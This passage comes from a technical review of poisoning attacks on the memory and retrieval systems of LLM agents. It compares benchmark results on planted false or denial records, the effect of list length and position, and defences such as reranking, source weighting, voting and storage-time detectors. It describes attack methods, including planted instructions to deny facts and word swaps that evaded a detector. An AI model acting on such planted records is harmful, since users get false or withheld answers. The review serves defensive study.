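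Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on larger models in *MUDDLE*, a benchmark from August 2026. They asked 270 questions about long documents and added either hard negatives or random documents of similar length. The table shows the share of answers that a judging model accepted.

| Documents given to the reader | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
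| Source and 2 random documents | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 2 hard negatives | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 4 random documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and 4 hard negatives | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Adding four hard negatives lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 5.6 points, while adding four random documents lowered it by 1.5, so similarity explains most of its loss. For Grok, random documents caused more than half of the loss. Gemini's scores barely changed. Each setting had only one run. The added documents were also 10 to 40 pages long, so the results may not carry over to lists of one-sentence memories.

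*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a memory store. Each model had to find one record among 300, in an input of about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were unrelated or described a different attribute. When all the records followed the same template but described different entities, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's fall was statistically significant. Mem0's lists may resemble this harder case, since they contain many short sentences about the same few people.

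Distractors reduce accuracy less in a larger model on some tasks, but not all. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 50, accuracy on maths questions fell from 96.5% to 80.0% for Qwen3 4B but only from 92.5% to 91.0% for Qwen3 14B. On another task, however, the larger model also lost accuracy, by 7.5 points. Distractors that were more similar lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on maths and 31.3 on analogies, but raised it by 4.0 on the third task.

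Length alone seems to matter less for recent models. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no statistically significant change in accuracy as the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, although Gemini's score fell from 71% to 60%. The added text was filler, so this test doesn't show how these models would handle hard negatives. Raising k from 10 to 30 in Mem0 adds only about 700 tokens, at about 35 tokens per record, so any harm to a current reader model would more likely come from the content of the records than from their length.

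### Nonsense records in Mem0

Two of the attacks that Piehl and colleagues tested lowered F1 without using deliberate false claims. For every clean memory, one attack added a copy with random misspellings, and the other added a copy with its words in random order. The table shows the average fall in F1 for both attacks, and for contradictions as a comparison, at k = 10 with the Llama reader.

| Planted records | Mem0 | A-Mem |
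|---|---|---|
| Misspelled copies | 44.3% | 9.1% |
| Shuffled copies | 38.4% | 6.3% |
| Contradictions | 50.1% | 10.1% |

In Mem0, the nonsense records caused at least three quarters as much damage as contradictions did, so most of the harm from contradictions might come from having so many near-copies in the store, whatever they claim. But some of the nonsense records may also make false claims, since a misspelling can change a date and shuffling can turn "Dana visited Marcus" into "Marcus visited Dana".

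One explanation is that the copies act as hard negatives, memories that are similar but unhelpful, and confuse the model reading them. Another is that they push useful memories out of the list. Planting records can do this, whereas raising k only makes the list longer. Here the copies could take about five of the ten places.

Losing five clean memories doesn't seem enough to explain such a large fall. Without an attack, reducing k from 20 to 10 lowered Mem0's overall F1 by 2.5 points, whereas the nonsense records lowered it by about 11 points. Shuffled copies also reduced F1 by 51% on single-hop questions but only 22% on multi-hop ones. If displacement explained the fall, multi-hop questions should have suffered most, because they need several records.

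Confusion doesn't fully explain the results either. A better reader should reduce losses from confusion, and it did in A-Mem, where contradictions lowered F1 by 10.1% with Llama 3.2 3B but only 2.0% with Gemma 3 27B. In Mem0, F1 fell by about 50% with both. This suggests that much of Mem0's loss happens before the reader receives the list, either because useful records rank too low or because Mem0's update step has altered or deleted them. Piehl and colleagues did not report results for the nonsense attacks with larger readers, so it is unclear whether the same is true of those attacks.

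To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to record whether each list contains the clean memory that answers the question. Let E be the share of questions for which it does, $A_1$ the accuracy on those questions, and $A_0$ the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = E A_1 + (1 - E) A_0$$

Displacement and deletion lower E, while distraction lowers $A_1$. Ghaffari and colleagues recommend reporting both quantities. The hit rate cannot replace E, because a list can count as a hit with or without the useful memory. If E falls, checking whether the useful memory is still in the store would distinguish displacement from deletion.

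Repeating the nonsense attacks at k = 20 would also help show whether the copies do more than take up places in the list. If that is all they do, a list of 20 should contain about ten clean memories, and F1 should be close to 23.60, Mem0's clean score at k = 10. If the copies distract the reader, or if Mem0 has deleted the originals, F1 should stay much lower. Piehl and colleagues did test contradictions at k = 20, and F1 stayed far below 23.60, so displacement alone cannot explain that attack.

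## Why one poisoned memory can outweigh several clean ones

Clean memories dilute a poisoned one only if they influence the model's answer. If all memories had equal influence, a single poisoned memory in a list of ten would rarely change the answer. In practice, models follow some memories far more readily than others, and an attacker can choose what kind to plant.

### A correct record that the reader ignored

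Piehl and colleagues give an example from LoCoMo, using a question about when Gina launched an advertising campaign for her shop. The memory system retrieved a clean memory of the launch, dated 29 January 2023, along with a poisoned memory containing an instruction to deny that the campaign took place. The model gave the right date without the poisoned memory, but with it replied that it had no information about Gina launching a campaign.

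The clean memory records one event and has no bearing on how the reader should answer, while the instruction applies to every question about the campaign, whatever the facts are. A second or third clean memory would add facts without cancelling the instruction, so a longer list of memories may not help much.

A poisoned memory can also influence the answer more than clean ones do without giving instructions. If it restates the expected question and answers it, it may look like the most direct evidence in the list, while the clean memory might mention the answer only in passing. It can also give the model a reason to disregard the true record. For example, the false statement that Dana has gone back to eating meat makes the record that she has been a vegetarian since June look out of date.

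Most systems do little to help the reader tell these records apart. Piehl and colleagues point out that systems usually treat all retrieved memories as equally authoritative. Mem0's 2025 prompt tells the reader to prefer the most recent memory when two conflict, but this rule can favour an attacker who writes last. The rule also can't explain the Gina example, where only the clean memory had a date.

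### Which records did the most damage

The table shows how much F1 fell for each kind of poisoned memory that Piehl and colleagues wrote to imitate clean ones, except the nonsense copies. The reader was Llama 3.2 3B, and k was 10.

| What the poisoned memory contains | Mem0 | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that there is no information about the subject (general negation) | 72.9% | 13.9% |
| An instruction to always deny knowing about the subject (harsh instruction) | 71.5% | 27.1% |
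| An instruction not to answer questions about it (refusal) | 68.0% | 10.0% |
| A milder instruction to say there is no information | 64.7% | 22.7% |
| The opposite of a clean memory (contradiction) | 50.1% | 10.1% |
| A clean memory with its main claim negated (negation) | 49.1% | 5.6% |

All the A-Mem figures except the one for negation are about two points higher than the paper's own F1 scores imply, but correcting them would not change the broad pattern.

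F1 exaggerates the gap between denials and false facts, because a wrong date still earns credit for shared words, while a reply saying there is no information usually earns none. Counting exact matches avoids this problem. Of the answers that Mem0 got exactly right without an attack, general negations spoiled 91%, harsh instructions 87% and contradictions 75%. Denials still did more damage than false facts, but by a smaller margin than under F1.

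The order of harm also differs between the two systems. In A-Mem, the two instructions to deny knowledge did the most harm, far more than general negations. Since much of Mem0's loss probably occurs before the reader receives the list, A-Mem's results may better show how a reader weighs records.

These attacks had little effect on A-Mem when it used a larger reader, GPT-oss 20B, which lost 2.4% of its F1 to contradictions, 4.2% to general negations and 4.7% to harsh instructions. With Mem0, the same reader lost between 51% and 72% of its F1.

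GPT-oss 20B with A-Mem lost 48.4% of its F1 when Piehl and colleagues planted one record per question that restated the question and gave a false answer. Across all three readers and both memory systems, this attack reduced F1 by 40% to 52%. Records adapted from *PoisonedRAG*, which also targeted particular questions, reduced it by only 4% to 13%. Without hit rates for both attacks, we can't tell whether the more harmful records ranked higher or influenced the answer more once retrieved.

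### One passage against nineteen clean ones

The attacks that imitate clean memories plant one poisoned record for every clean one, so they don't show whether a single record can outweigh several. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested this directly with document collections. For each of 100 Natural Questions items, they planted one passage that names the correct answer, rejects it and supports a false one. They kept this passage in the list at every k and filled the other places with clean passages. The table shows how often the reply contained the false answer.

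| Passages in the list (k) | Clean passages among them | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 4 | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 9 | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 93% | 83% |

Because the list always included the poison, these figures measure $U(k)$, the chance that the reader acts on it. Nineteen clean passages lowered this chance by three points for Llama and not at all for Mistral. If Llama weighed passages as the earlier formula assumes, the poisoned one would need a weight of

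$$w = \frac{0.83 \times 19}{0.17} \approx 93$$

compared with about six for the *PoisonedRAG* texts. The same calculation at k = 5 gives a weight of 29, so a fixed weight doesn't describe this reader well. It seems to have accepted the passage's account of the disagreement, and more clean passages made little difference.

The scoring may overstate the effect, because a reply that mentions both answers counts as a success. Zhurekbay and colleagues also removed the denial from the passage, leaving only the false claim. At k = 5, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 75% with the denial, averaged over four readers and three datasets.

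### How often agents act on retrieved poison

*MemoryDojo* measures the same step in agents with a working memory. Once the poison was in the store, Yang and colleagues counted the later tasks for which the system retrieved some form of it, and the tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last two columns below show the second count divided by the first. The reader was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the later tasks came from the same domain as the poisoned one, such as banking or travel.

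| Memory system | Tasks with poison retrieved | Acted on, original poison | Acted on, optimised poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 89.8% | 23.4% | 47.1% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 64.1% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 32.1% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

In four of the systems, the agent acted on the original poison in just under a quarter of the cases where it was retrieved. The attack still succeeded almost three times as often with A-Mem as with Graphiti, because A-Mem retrieved the poison far more often. The rate for Mem0 may be lower because Mem0 extracts facts, and a retrieval counted even when the record kept only a fragment of the poison.

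Letta's figure rose from 24% to 64% when Yang and colleagues had another model repeatedly revise the poison to suit each memory system. Letta retrieved the revised poison only slightly more often, in 72% of tasks, so most of the increase came from what happened after retrieval.

Repetition may partly explain why one poisoned memory can outweigh several clean ones. When an agent carries out a planted instruction, it may save a record of doing so, which becomes another poisoned memory. For Letta, the share of poisoned retrievals that included both the original record and a later copy or rewritten version rose from 21% to 53%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make the instruction look like an established requirement, so the 64% doesn't isolate the effect of a single record.

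Letta resisted the attack much better when Yang and colleagues first filled the store with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from all four domains. It retrieved the poison in 8% of tasks, and the agent acted on it in none of them. With A-Mem, the agent still acted on 12% of retrievals. Yang and colleagues think the older memories affected how Letta summarized new material and what it moved into its core memory, which it keeps in the model's input. If so, the poison that reached the reader may have been weaker as well as rarer.

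### Poison that fits the task

The same poisoned memory can influence one conversation and be useless in another. Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on new tasks, half related to the planted memory and half unrelated. The table gives the range across the models.

| | Retrieved, related task | Retrieved, unrelated task | Used, related task | Used, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 90–95% | 3–8% | 42–85% | 0–6% |
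| Agent tasks | 94–98% | 13–18% | 60–89% | 6–17% |

In the last two columns, the model had the poisoned memory in its input. These columns appear to cover all 100 tasks of each kind, whether or not the search would have found the memory, so retrieval cannot explain the difference between them.

Pulipaka and colleagues call their explanation "contextual assimilation". A planted preference for a brand of drink fits naturally into shopping advice, so the model can use it and still seem helpful. In a conversation about tax, the model has no reason to mention it. Yang and colleagues similarly found that when the later task came from a different domain, their agents retrieved the poison less often, but their tendency to act on it fell more.

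This matters for a larger k, because the records it adds are less similar to the query. Let r be the rank of a single poisoned memory and $u(j)$ the chance that the reader uses it from rank j. If the other records make no difference, attack success is

$$A(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Pr[r = j]\,u(j)$$

Raising k by one adds $\Pr[r = k+1]\,u(k+1)$. If $u(j)$ falls quickly with rank, the hit rate can climb while attack success hardly changes.

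The results for unrelated tasks suggest that if a list were long enough to always include the planted memory, models would use it in at most 6% of conversations. The risk is larger for agents. An instruction about how to handle files, for instance, can apply to many tasks unrelated to the document it came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the planted memory in 13% of unrelated tasks and used it in 17% of cases when it was in the input, for an overall rate of about 2%. A list that always included it could bring that rate close to 17%.

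A low-ranked record can still be related to the question. Each LoCoMo conversation involves two people, so the records ranked 11th to 30th in the Mem0 experiment may still have been close to the question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that planted documents can influence the answer without ranking highest, in tests on reader models with four to eight billion parameters. A false record about Dana's diet might rank below several true records about her and still change the menu.

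The wording around the memories may also affect how readily a model uses them. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the system prompts of commercial assistants from leaked copies. Claude's prompt included a warning that stored memories might be malicious and an instruction to ignore suspicious ones, while ChatGPT's only had rules about what to save. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the planted memory in 69% of related conversations, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.5, though it had the lowest rate in related agent tasks, at 60%. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures are weak evidence of the warning's effect.

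### Where the record stands in the list

If the program lists records from most to least similar, a larger k adds records to the end of the list, where they have the most influence on some language models.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) tested a single false document at different places in a list of 10 or 50. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary system without defences.

| Reader and dataset | False document first, k = 10 → 50 | False document last, k = 10 → 50 |
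|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, RealtimeQA | 51.0% → 55.0% | 42.0% → 33.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 47.8% → 52.0% | 42.8% → 42.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 43.6% → 49.2% | 35.0% → 25.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | 45.0% → 45.0% | 55.0% → 61.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 58.6% → 59.0% | 63.6% → 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 43.4% → 42.4% | 57.6% → 60.8% |

Adding 40 documents raised Llama's accuracy by four to six points when the false document came first, as dilution would predict. When the false document came last, the extra documents did not help, and accuracy fell by about nine points on two of the datasets. GPT-4o-mini mostly showed the opposite pattern. The extra documents made it do worse on all three datasets when the false document came first, and also made it do worse at writing biographies when the false document came last.

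The effect was much stronger when the planted document contained an instruction. At k = 10, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions was 58.4% without an attack, 37.4% with the instruction first and 9.6% with it last.

Llama 3.2 3B was also the reader in the Mem0 depth experiment. If Mem0 listed its memories in order of similarity, raising k would have put the new poisoned memories where this reader gives them the most weight. That could offset some of the benefit of their lower relevance and may have contributed to the small declines at k = 30.

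Other results suggest that position matters less. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) moved a highly distracting passage through a list of weak distractors. The chance that Qwen 2.5 7B answered instead of abstaining was 36% to 44% with the passage at either end, and 28% to 34% with it in the middle. When they instead rearranged the top five passages from a real search, no ordering differed significantly from a random one for any of four models. They explain that useful and distracting passages both tend to rank near the top, so reordering helps or hurts both. But their lists contained no planted text, and an average over ordinary questions could hide the advantage one poisoned record gains from a good position.

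Position also made little difference to the *DenialRAG* passage. Zhurekbay and colleagues placed it at each of five positions, and the attack succeeded 93% to 95% of the time with Mistral 7B and 89% to 93% with Llama 3.1 8B. These rates were so high that a better position could not have raised them much.

### Whether stronger readers resist

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five attacks on eight models, planting one passage per question. On average, all five attacks were less effective against the four models the researchers classed as frontier models than against the four cheaper ones. DenialRAG's success rate was 84% on the cheaper models and 53% on the frontier models. The gap was smaller for CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as outdated, at 77% and 65%.

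The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows attack success at k = 5 for four of the readers, averaged over three datasets. All the models used the same search, so the differences within each column come from the reader.

| Reader | Plain false claim | Denial of the correct answer | Correct answer presented as outdated | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 90% | 77% | 49% |
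| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 69% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 40% | 79% | 55% |

GPT-5.2 followed the direct instruction almost twice as often as Mistral 7B, a far smaller model. GPT-5.5 resisted the denial better than any other model in the study, but it accepted the supposed update about as often as Mistral did.

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a denial against what it learned in training, but can't easily check an update, because the retrieved passage might be newer than its training data. Training may have covered how many episodes a television series has, but it didn't cover Dana's diet or Gina's advertising. A model can therefore check almost none of its records about a user, so the resistance that frontier models show on public facts may not carry over to memory systems.

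Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between two open-weight models in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. They planted documents that repeated a question and gave a false answer, and tested 432 combinations of settings with k between 2 and 5. The attack succeeded 16.9 percentage points more often with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout. Gpt-oss-120b also declined to answer 8.0 points less often and answered correctly 8.8 points less often. In A-Mem, the smaller gpt-oss-20b had resisted denials and contradictions but not records that answered the question directly. Both results suggest that the gpt-oss models readily accept a direct answer.

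## Defences and the choice of k

Retrieving fewer memories is the easiest defence against poisoned ones, but it also leaves out some memories that contain the answer. Most other defences let the designer retrieve more memories and try to remove the poisoned ones, outvote them or keep them out of the store. How well these defences work often also depends on k, the number of memories retrieved.

### Retrieving fewer records

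A small k keeps out poisoned memories that rank below the cut-off, but not one that ranks first. It can also prevent a split attack from being retrieved in full. For example, retrieving only two records leaves out at least one part of an attack split across three.

The accuracy lost by lowering k depends on how many records a question needs. In the *MemPoison* benchmark, clean accuracy was very low with no retrieval but about the same at every k from 1 upwards, so a designer would lose little by choosing k = 1. The losses were larger on LoCoMo. Chhikara and colleagues' comparison system was about 11 points less accurate when it retrieved one chunk instead of two, and Mem0's clean F1 on multi-hop questions was 3.7 points lower when it retrieved 10 records instead of 30.

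To decide whether a larger k is worth the risk, a designer can weigh the gain on clean stores against the loss on poisoned ones. Let a be the share of queries that go to a poisoned store, B the rise in the clean score when k increases, and D the fall in the score under attack. The larger k gives a better average score when

$$(1-a)B > aD \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad a < \frac{B}{B + D}$$

When Piehl and colleagues raised k from 10 to 20 in Mem0, the clean score rose by 2.54 points, and the attacked score fell by 0.16 to 0.85 points, depending on the attack. By this measure, going back to k = 10 is a poor defence, because the longer list would give better answers on average unless poisoned stores received most of the queries (at least 75% for the most damaging attack and 94% for the least).

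An average score treats every wrong answer alike, though, and returning another patient's records is much worse than returning nothing. If an answer that the attacker chose does c times as much harm as an ordinary error, and D is now the rise in attack success, the condition becomes

$$a < \frac{B}{B + cD}$$

In Sunil and colleagues' test of a health-record agent using GPT-4o-mini, attack success was 32 points higher at k = 10 than at k = 3. Suppose that k = 10 also improved clean accuracy by five points, and that a mix-up between patients was 20 times as bad as an ordinary error. Then k = 10 would be the better choice only if fewer than about one query in 130 went to a poisoned memory store.

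A system can also choose k separately for each query, for example by keeping only records above a similarity threshold. This shortens the list for simple questions, but poisoned memories often have the highest similarity. In the example of Dana's dinner, a threshold of 0.90 would keep the dinner date, the lasagne and a false record with a similarity of 0.98, but drop the record that Dana is a vegetarian, which scores 0.88.

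Another option is to retrieve more records only when a question seems to need several facts. That would recover the vegetarian record. But a split attack also needs several records at once, so the system would retrieve the most records for the questions where such an attack is most likely to work.

### Searching widely and reading little

In a two-stage search, a reranker picks the final k records from a pool of K candidates, so the system can consider many records without giving the language model a long list.

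In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks on document collections, first with an ordinary search and then with a system that also cut documents into chunks and reranked them. The table shows the results for Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the reader. RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG are earlier published attacks, while Nie and colleagues designed CRCP themselves to survive chunking and reranking.

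| | Ordinary search | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, attack success | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox, attack success | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG, attack success | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP, attack success | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy without an attack | 46.2% | 45.1% |

The two extra steps stopped most of the older attacks and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. They made almost no difference to CRCP, which succeeded between 89% and 96% of the time across six readers and three datasets.

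The good results may be due largely to chunking. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded 16.7% of the time in Nie and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% for the planted texts in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. The two tests differed in chunking as well as in their rerankers and readers. Nie and colleagues also measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question its best chunk kept. For PoisonedRAG, the median was 32% with 128-character chunks and about 70% with 512-character chunks.

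A memory store would gain less from chunking because its records are already short, and a poisoned memory is often a single sentence that makes sense by itself. The closest equivalent to chunking in *MemPoison* is a store that splits each message into separate facts. Without any defence, attacks corrupted 56.6% of answers with this store and 67.9% with one that kept messages whole. Splitting helped far less than chunking and reranking did against PoisonedRAG.

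A larger pool can help by adding clean memories, but it can also include a poisoned memory that the first stage ranked low and the reranker ranks high. The share of final lists that contain a poisoned memory may therefore rise or fall as K grows.

A system can filter the pool instead of reranking it. Sung and colleagues fetched 50 candidates and went down the ranking, rejecting any that contained too large a share of the question's words, with rare words counting for more, until ten had passed. They measured the quality of the results with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

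With the rejection threshold at 95% of the question's words, the filter removed every planted document that repeated the whole question. Clean ranking quality fell slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus questions are short, so genuine documents often contain all their words.

The filter was less selective against planted documents that used only four words from the question. At the same threshold, at least one of them reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact questions and 22.3% of NFCorpus questions. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut these rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but clean quality fell to 0.082 and 0.065 because the filter was rejecting documents for the same overlap with the question that makes them useful.

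Sung and colleagues also tried a reranker that avoids choosing documents similar to those already in the list, which might break up a group of near-identical planted documents. It improved the ranking a little, but planted documents still reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact questions and 91.0% of NFCorpus questions, the same as before. Removing duplicates reduces the number of poisoned documents retrieved, but it doesn't lower the hit rate if one copy always remains.

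### Discounting records by source

A system that knows where each record came from can rank less trusted sources lower. The source-weighted search in *MemPoison* multiplies each record's relevance score by a weight:

$$s'(q, m) = \lambda_{\mathrm{source}(m)}\, s(q, m)$$

The weight is 1.0 for the original background records, 0.7 for user messages, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. At k = 3, this weighting reduced corruption from split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, but corruption from direct attacks barely changed, from 45.4% to 43.7%. When the researchers counted each family of similar cases equally, corruption from split attacks fell from 52% to 13%, and corruption from direct attacks stayed near 50%. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a point.

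The contrast makes sense because a split attack fails if any of its pieces drops out of the list, while a direct attack needs only one record to stay in the top three. Each store in the main tests was small, so there were probably few other records that could displace the discounted one.

This kind of defence changes the ranking but leaves the poisoned record in the store, so a larger k can undo it. Suppose the false record about Dana came from a tool result. Its score would fall from 0.98 to 0.39, moving it from first to sixth of the seven records. Retrieval would leave it out at k = 4 but return it at k = 10, along with the other six records. The good result for split attacks at k = 3 may not hold at Mem0's default of k = 10.

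The benchmark also makes defence easier than it might be in practice, because its clean background records all have the highest weight and every attack arrives through a source with a lower weight. In Piehl and colleagues' experiments, clean and poisoned memories entered Mem0 through the same kind of chat. If the defence gave them equal weights, their order would not change.

Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, found a similar problem in a shopping assistant that stored users' photographs, some of which carried hidden manipulations that steered later recommendations. Tracking where each image came from reduced the attack's success rate only from 82.3% to 79.8%, because users had uploaded the images in the normal way.

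Other systems score each record's content for trustworthiness. Sunil and colleagues based the score on checks of the agent's code and answers and a search for suspicious patterns, and stored a record only if it scored high enough. At retrieval, the system would lower the scores of older records, then ignore any record below 0.5. They ran 101 poisoned queries against two models, each of which also acted as its own guard.

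GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 records that reached the final check, including the legitimate ones, so the memory was empty and there was nothing to retrieve at any k. Gemini 2.0 Flash stored 82 of 151 records, 54 of them poisoned. All 82 had a perfect trust score of 1.0, so the retrieval filter would have removed none of them, and changing k would have had the same effect as with no filter.

Lowering trust in old records may even help an attacker who writes last. A true record about an allergy could lose some of its trust score after a year, while a false one written yesterday would keep its full score.

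### Answering from each record and taking a vote

RobustRAG (2024) limits the influence of each retrieved text, whereas the defences described so far try to keep poisoned texts from reaching the language model. The model answers from each text separately, and the system then combines the answers. An instruction in one poisoned text can affect the answer from that text but not the answers from the other texts.

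In the simplest version, each record casts one vote for an answer, and a record that does not contain an answer casts none. Suppose that N poisoned records all rank at the top and support the same false answer, and that a share b of the clean records supports the true one. The true answer wins when

$$b(k - N) > N \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad k > N + \frac{N}{b}$$

With five poisoned records, the list must contain at least 11 records for the true answer to outvote the false one, assuming every clean record supports the true answer. If only one clean record in five supports it, the list must contain at least 31. The table shows the votes for the false and true answers in four cases.

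| Records in the store | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five poisoned, every clean record has the answer | 5 to 5 | 5 to 15 | 5 to 45 |
| Five poisoned, one clean record in five has the answer | 5 to 1 | 5 to 3 | 5 to 9 |
| Five poisoned, only one clean record has the answer | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| One poisoned twin per clean record, every clean record has the answer | 5 to 5 | 10 to 10 | 25 to 25 |

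In the first two cases, a larger k can give a clear majority to a true answer that would otherwise lose. It cannot do so in the third, because the extra clean records add no votes, or in the fourth, because each added true vote is matched by a false one. Stores that merge repeated facts may often resemble the third case.

The same counting shows what a vote can guarantee. If t poisoned records enter a list of fixed length, they can displace up to t true votes and add t false ones. If v records would have supported the true answer without an attack, it is certain to win only when

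$$v - t > t \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad v > 2t$$

A system would need at least three records of the same fact to withstand a single poisoned one, and 11 to withstand five.

The result of the vote also depends on whether "I don't know" replies are counted. If they are, every irrelevant clean record adds a vote for having no information. Excluding them prevents this and also removes the vote of any poisoned memory that contains only a denial of knowledge. That could help Mem0 against general negations, unless the update step had already deleted the true record.

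Answering from each record separately also stops a split attack, because no single piece leads to the false conclusion. But it makes honest multi-hop questions harder to answer, because they also depend on combining records. For example, no single record contains enough information to decide what to cook for Dana on Saturday. The vote in the *InceptionRAG* experiments had both effects. The method needs about one model call per record, so it would need about 200 calls per question with the 200 memories that Mem0 used for its benchmark results.

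Later defences look for agreement in other ways. ReliabilityRAG searches for a large set of documents that do not contradict one another, giving priority to those that rank higher. A-MemGuard (2025) checks for consensus in agent memory by comparing the reasoning that related memories lead to. Both depend on the true records forming a majority or ranking well, so if poisoned memories dominate the list, the true one looks like the exception.

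Nie and colleagues tested their CRCP attack against three such successors. TrustRAG groups documents by their embeddings and resolves conflicts between documents, Astute RAG combines the documents with the model's own knowledge, and SeCon-RAG filters documents before checking for conflicts. Across four readers and three datasets, the attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time with no such defence and 65% to 79% of the time with these three.

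Nie and colleagues explain that their attack needs only one passage to rank first, not several planted documents that agree. One passage would not win an ordinary vote if many clean passages supported the true answer, so the result suggests that either few did or the systems gave the top passage extra weight. Astute RAG would probably help less in a memory store, because the model knows little about most users.

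Qian tested a related check in which the system reruns the agent, leaving out one retrieved record at a time, and looks for large changes in its plan. A second model also judges whether each record is relevant. Cleaning images before storage lowered attack success from 82.3% to 45.2%, and adding the retrieval check lowered it to 8.3%. An attacker who tried to avoid detection succeeded 18.4% of the time.

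The reruns add about 6.5 seconds per query at k = 5, or 1.8 seconds if they run in parallel, and the number of reruns grows with k. A longer list could also make the check less sensitive. If the list contains two poisoned memories that make the same claim, removing one may change nothing because the other still supports the answer. Removing an important true record can also change the plan as much as removing a false one. For example, the menu should change if the record of Dana's peanut allergy is removed.

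### Stopping poison before it enters the store

Checking records when they are stored reduces the number of poisoned memories that a retrieved list can contain. *MemPoison* compared several such checks at k = 3. In the table, the consistency check rejects new records that appear to overwrite trusted ones, and the judge is a language model that decides whether each record is safe and useful. The combined defence adds source weighting and a filter for unusual content to the consistency check. The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable.

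| Defence | Clean accuracy | Direct attacks | Split attacks | Dormant attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model as judge | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combined defence | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 61.3% | 50.9% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all direct attacks but fewer split and dormant ones, because the pieces of a split attack and the conditions of a dormant one can look harmless when they arrive. The perplexity filter did more harm than good. The researchers warn that such filters can reject legitimate web addresses, code and settings, while well-written poisoned text passes easily.

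The clean accuracy figures probably understate how much the consistency check and the combined defence would harm normal use. Both automatically accept the clean background records, so the test does not show how often they would reject a genuine change. For example, a true statement that Dana now eats fish contradicts the existing record just as a false one would. The researchers set adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of clean memories, which implies losing about 15%.

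As an extreme case, the researchers tested a rule that rejected every new record. It blocked all the attacks, but the models correctly answered only 2.2% of the tasks that required a legitimate update.

The short list also affects the results for split attacks. In 38.6% of cases, the store held every piece of the attack but the short list missed at least one. When all the pieces appeared together, they influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. If a larger k had brought in all the missing pieces and they had the same effect, they would have influenced the answer in about another 32% of cases. Some of the storage check's apparent protection may therefore come from k = 3.

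Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, uses the fact that poisoned memories tend to resemble the questions they target. It compares each new record with recent queries and rejects it if the similarity score s is unusually high:

$$s > \hat\mu + \kappa\hat\sigma$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for known clean records, and $\kappa$ sets the strictness. With $\kappa = 2$, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's records and 20% of InjecMEM's, with no false alarms. It caught none of AgentPoison's records with ordinary calibration, but all of them when Gowda calibrated it with queries containing the trigger.

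Gowda proves that, for a simplified version of the score, small continuous changes to an embedding that make a record harder to detect also make it rank lower. But text changes one word at a time, and swapping in a synonym can leave the embedding almost unchanged. In tests with an attacker who knew the detector's settings, replacing a few words let 80% to 100% of the poisoned records escape detection without reducing their retrieval.

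Even without synonyms, a larger k weakens this trade-off. In simplified form, suppose the detector rejects records whose similarity to a familiar question is above a threshold $\tau$. Let $s_k$ be the similarity of the clean record in place k. A poisoned memory can avoid rejection and still enter the list if its similarity lies between the two:

$$s_k < s < \tau$$

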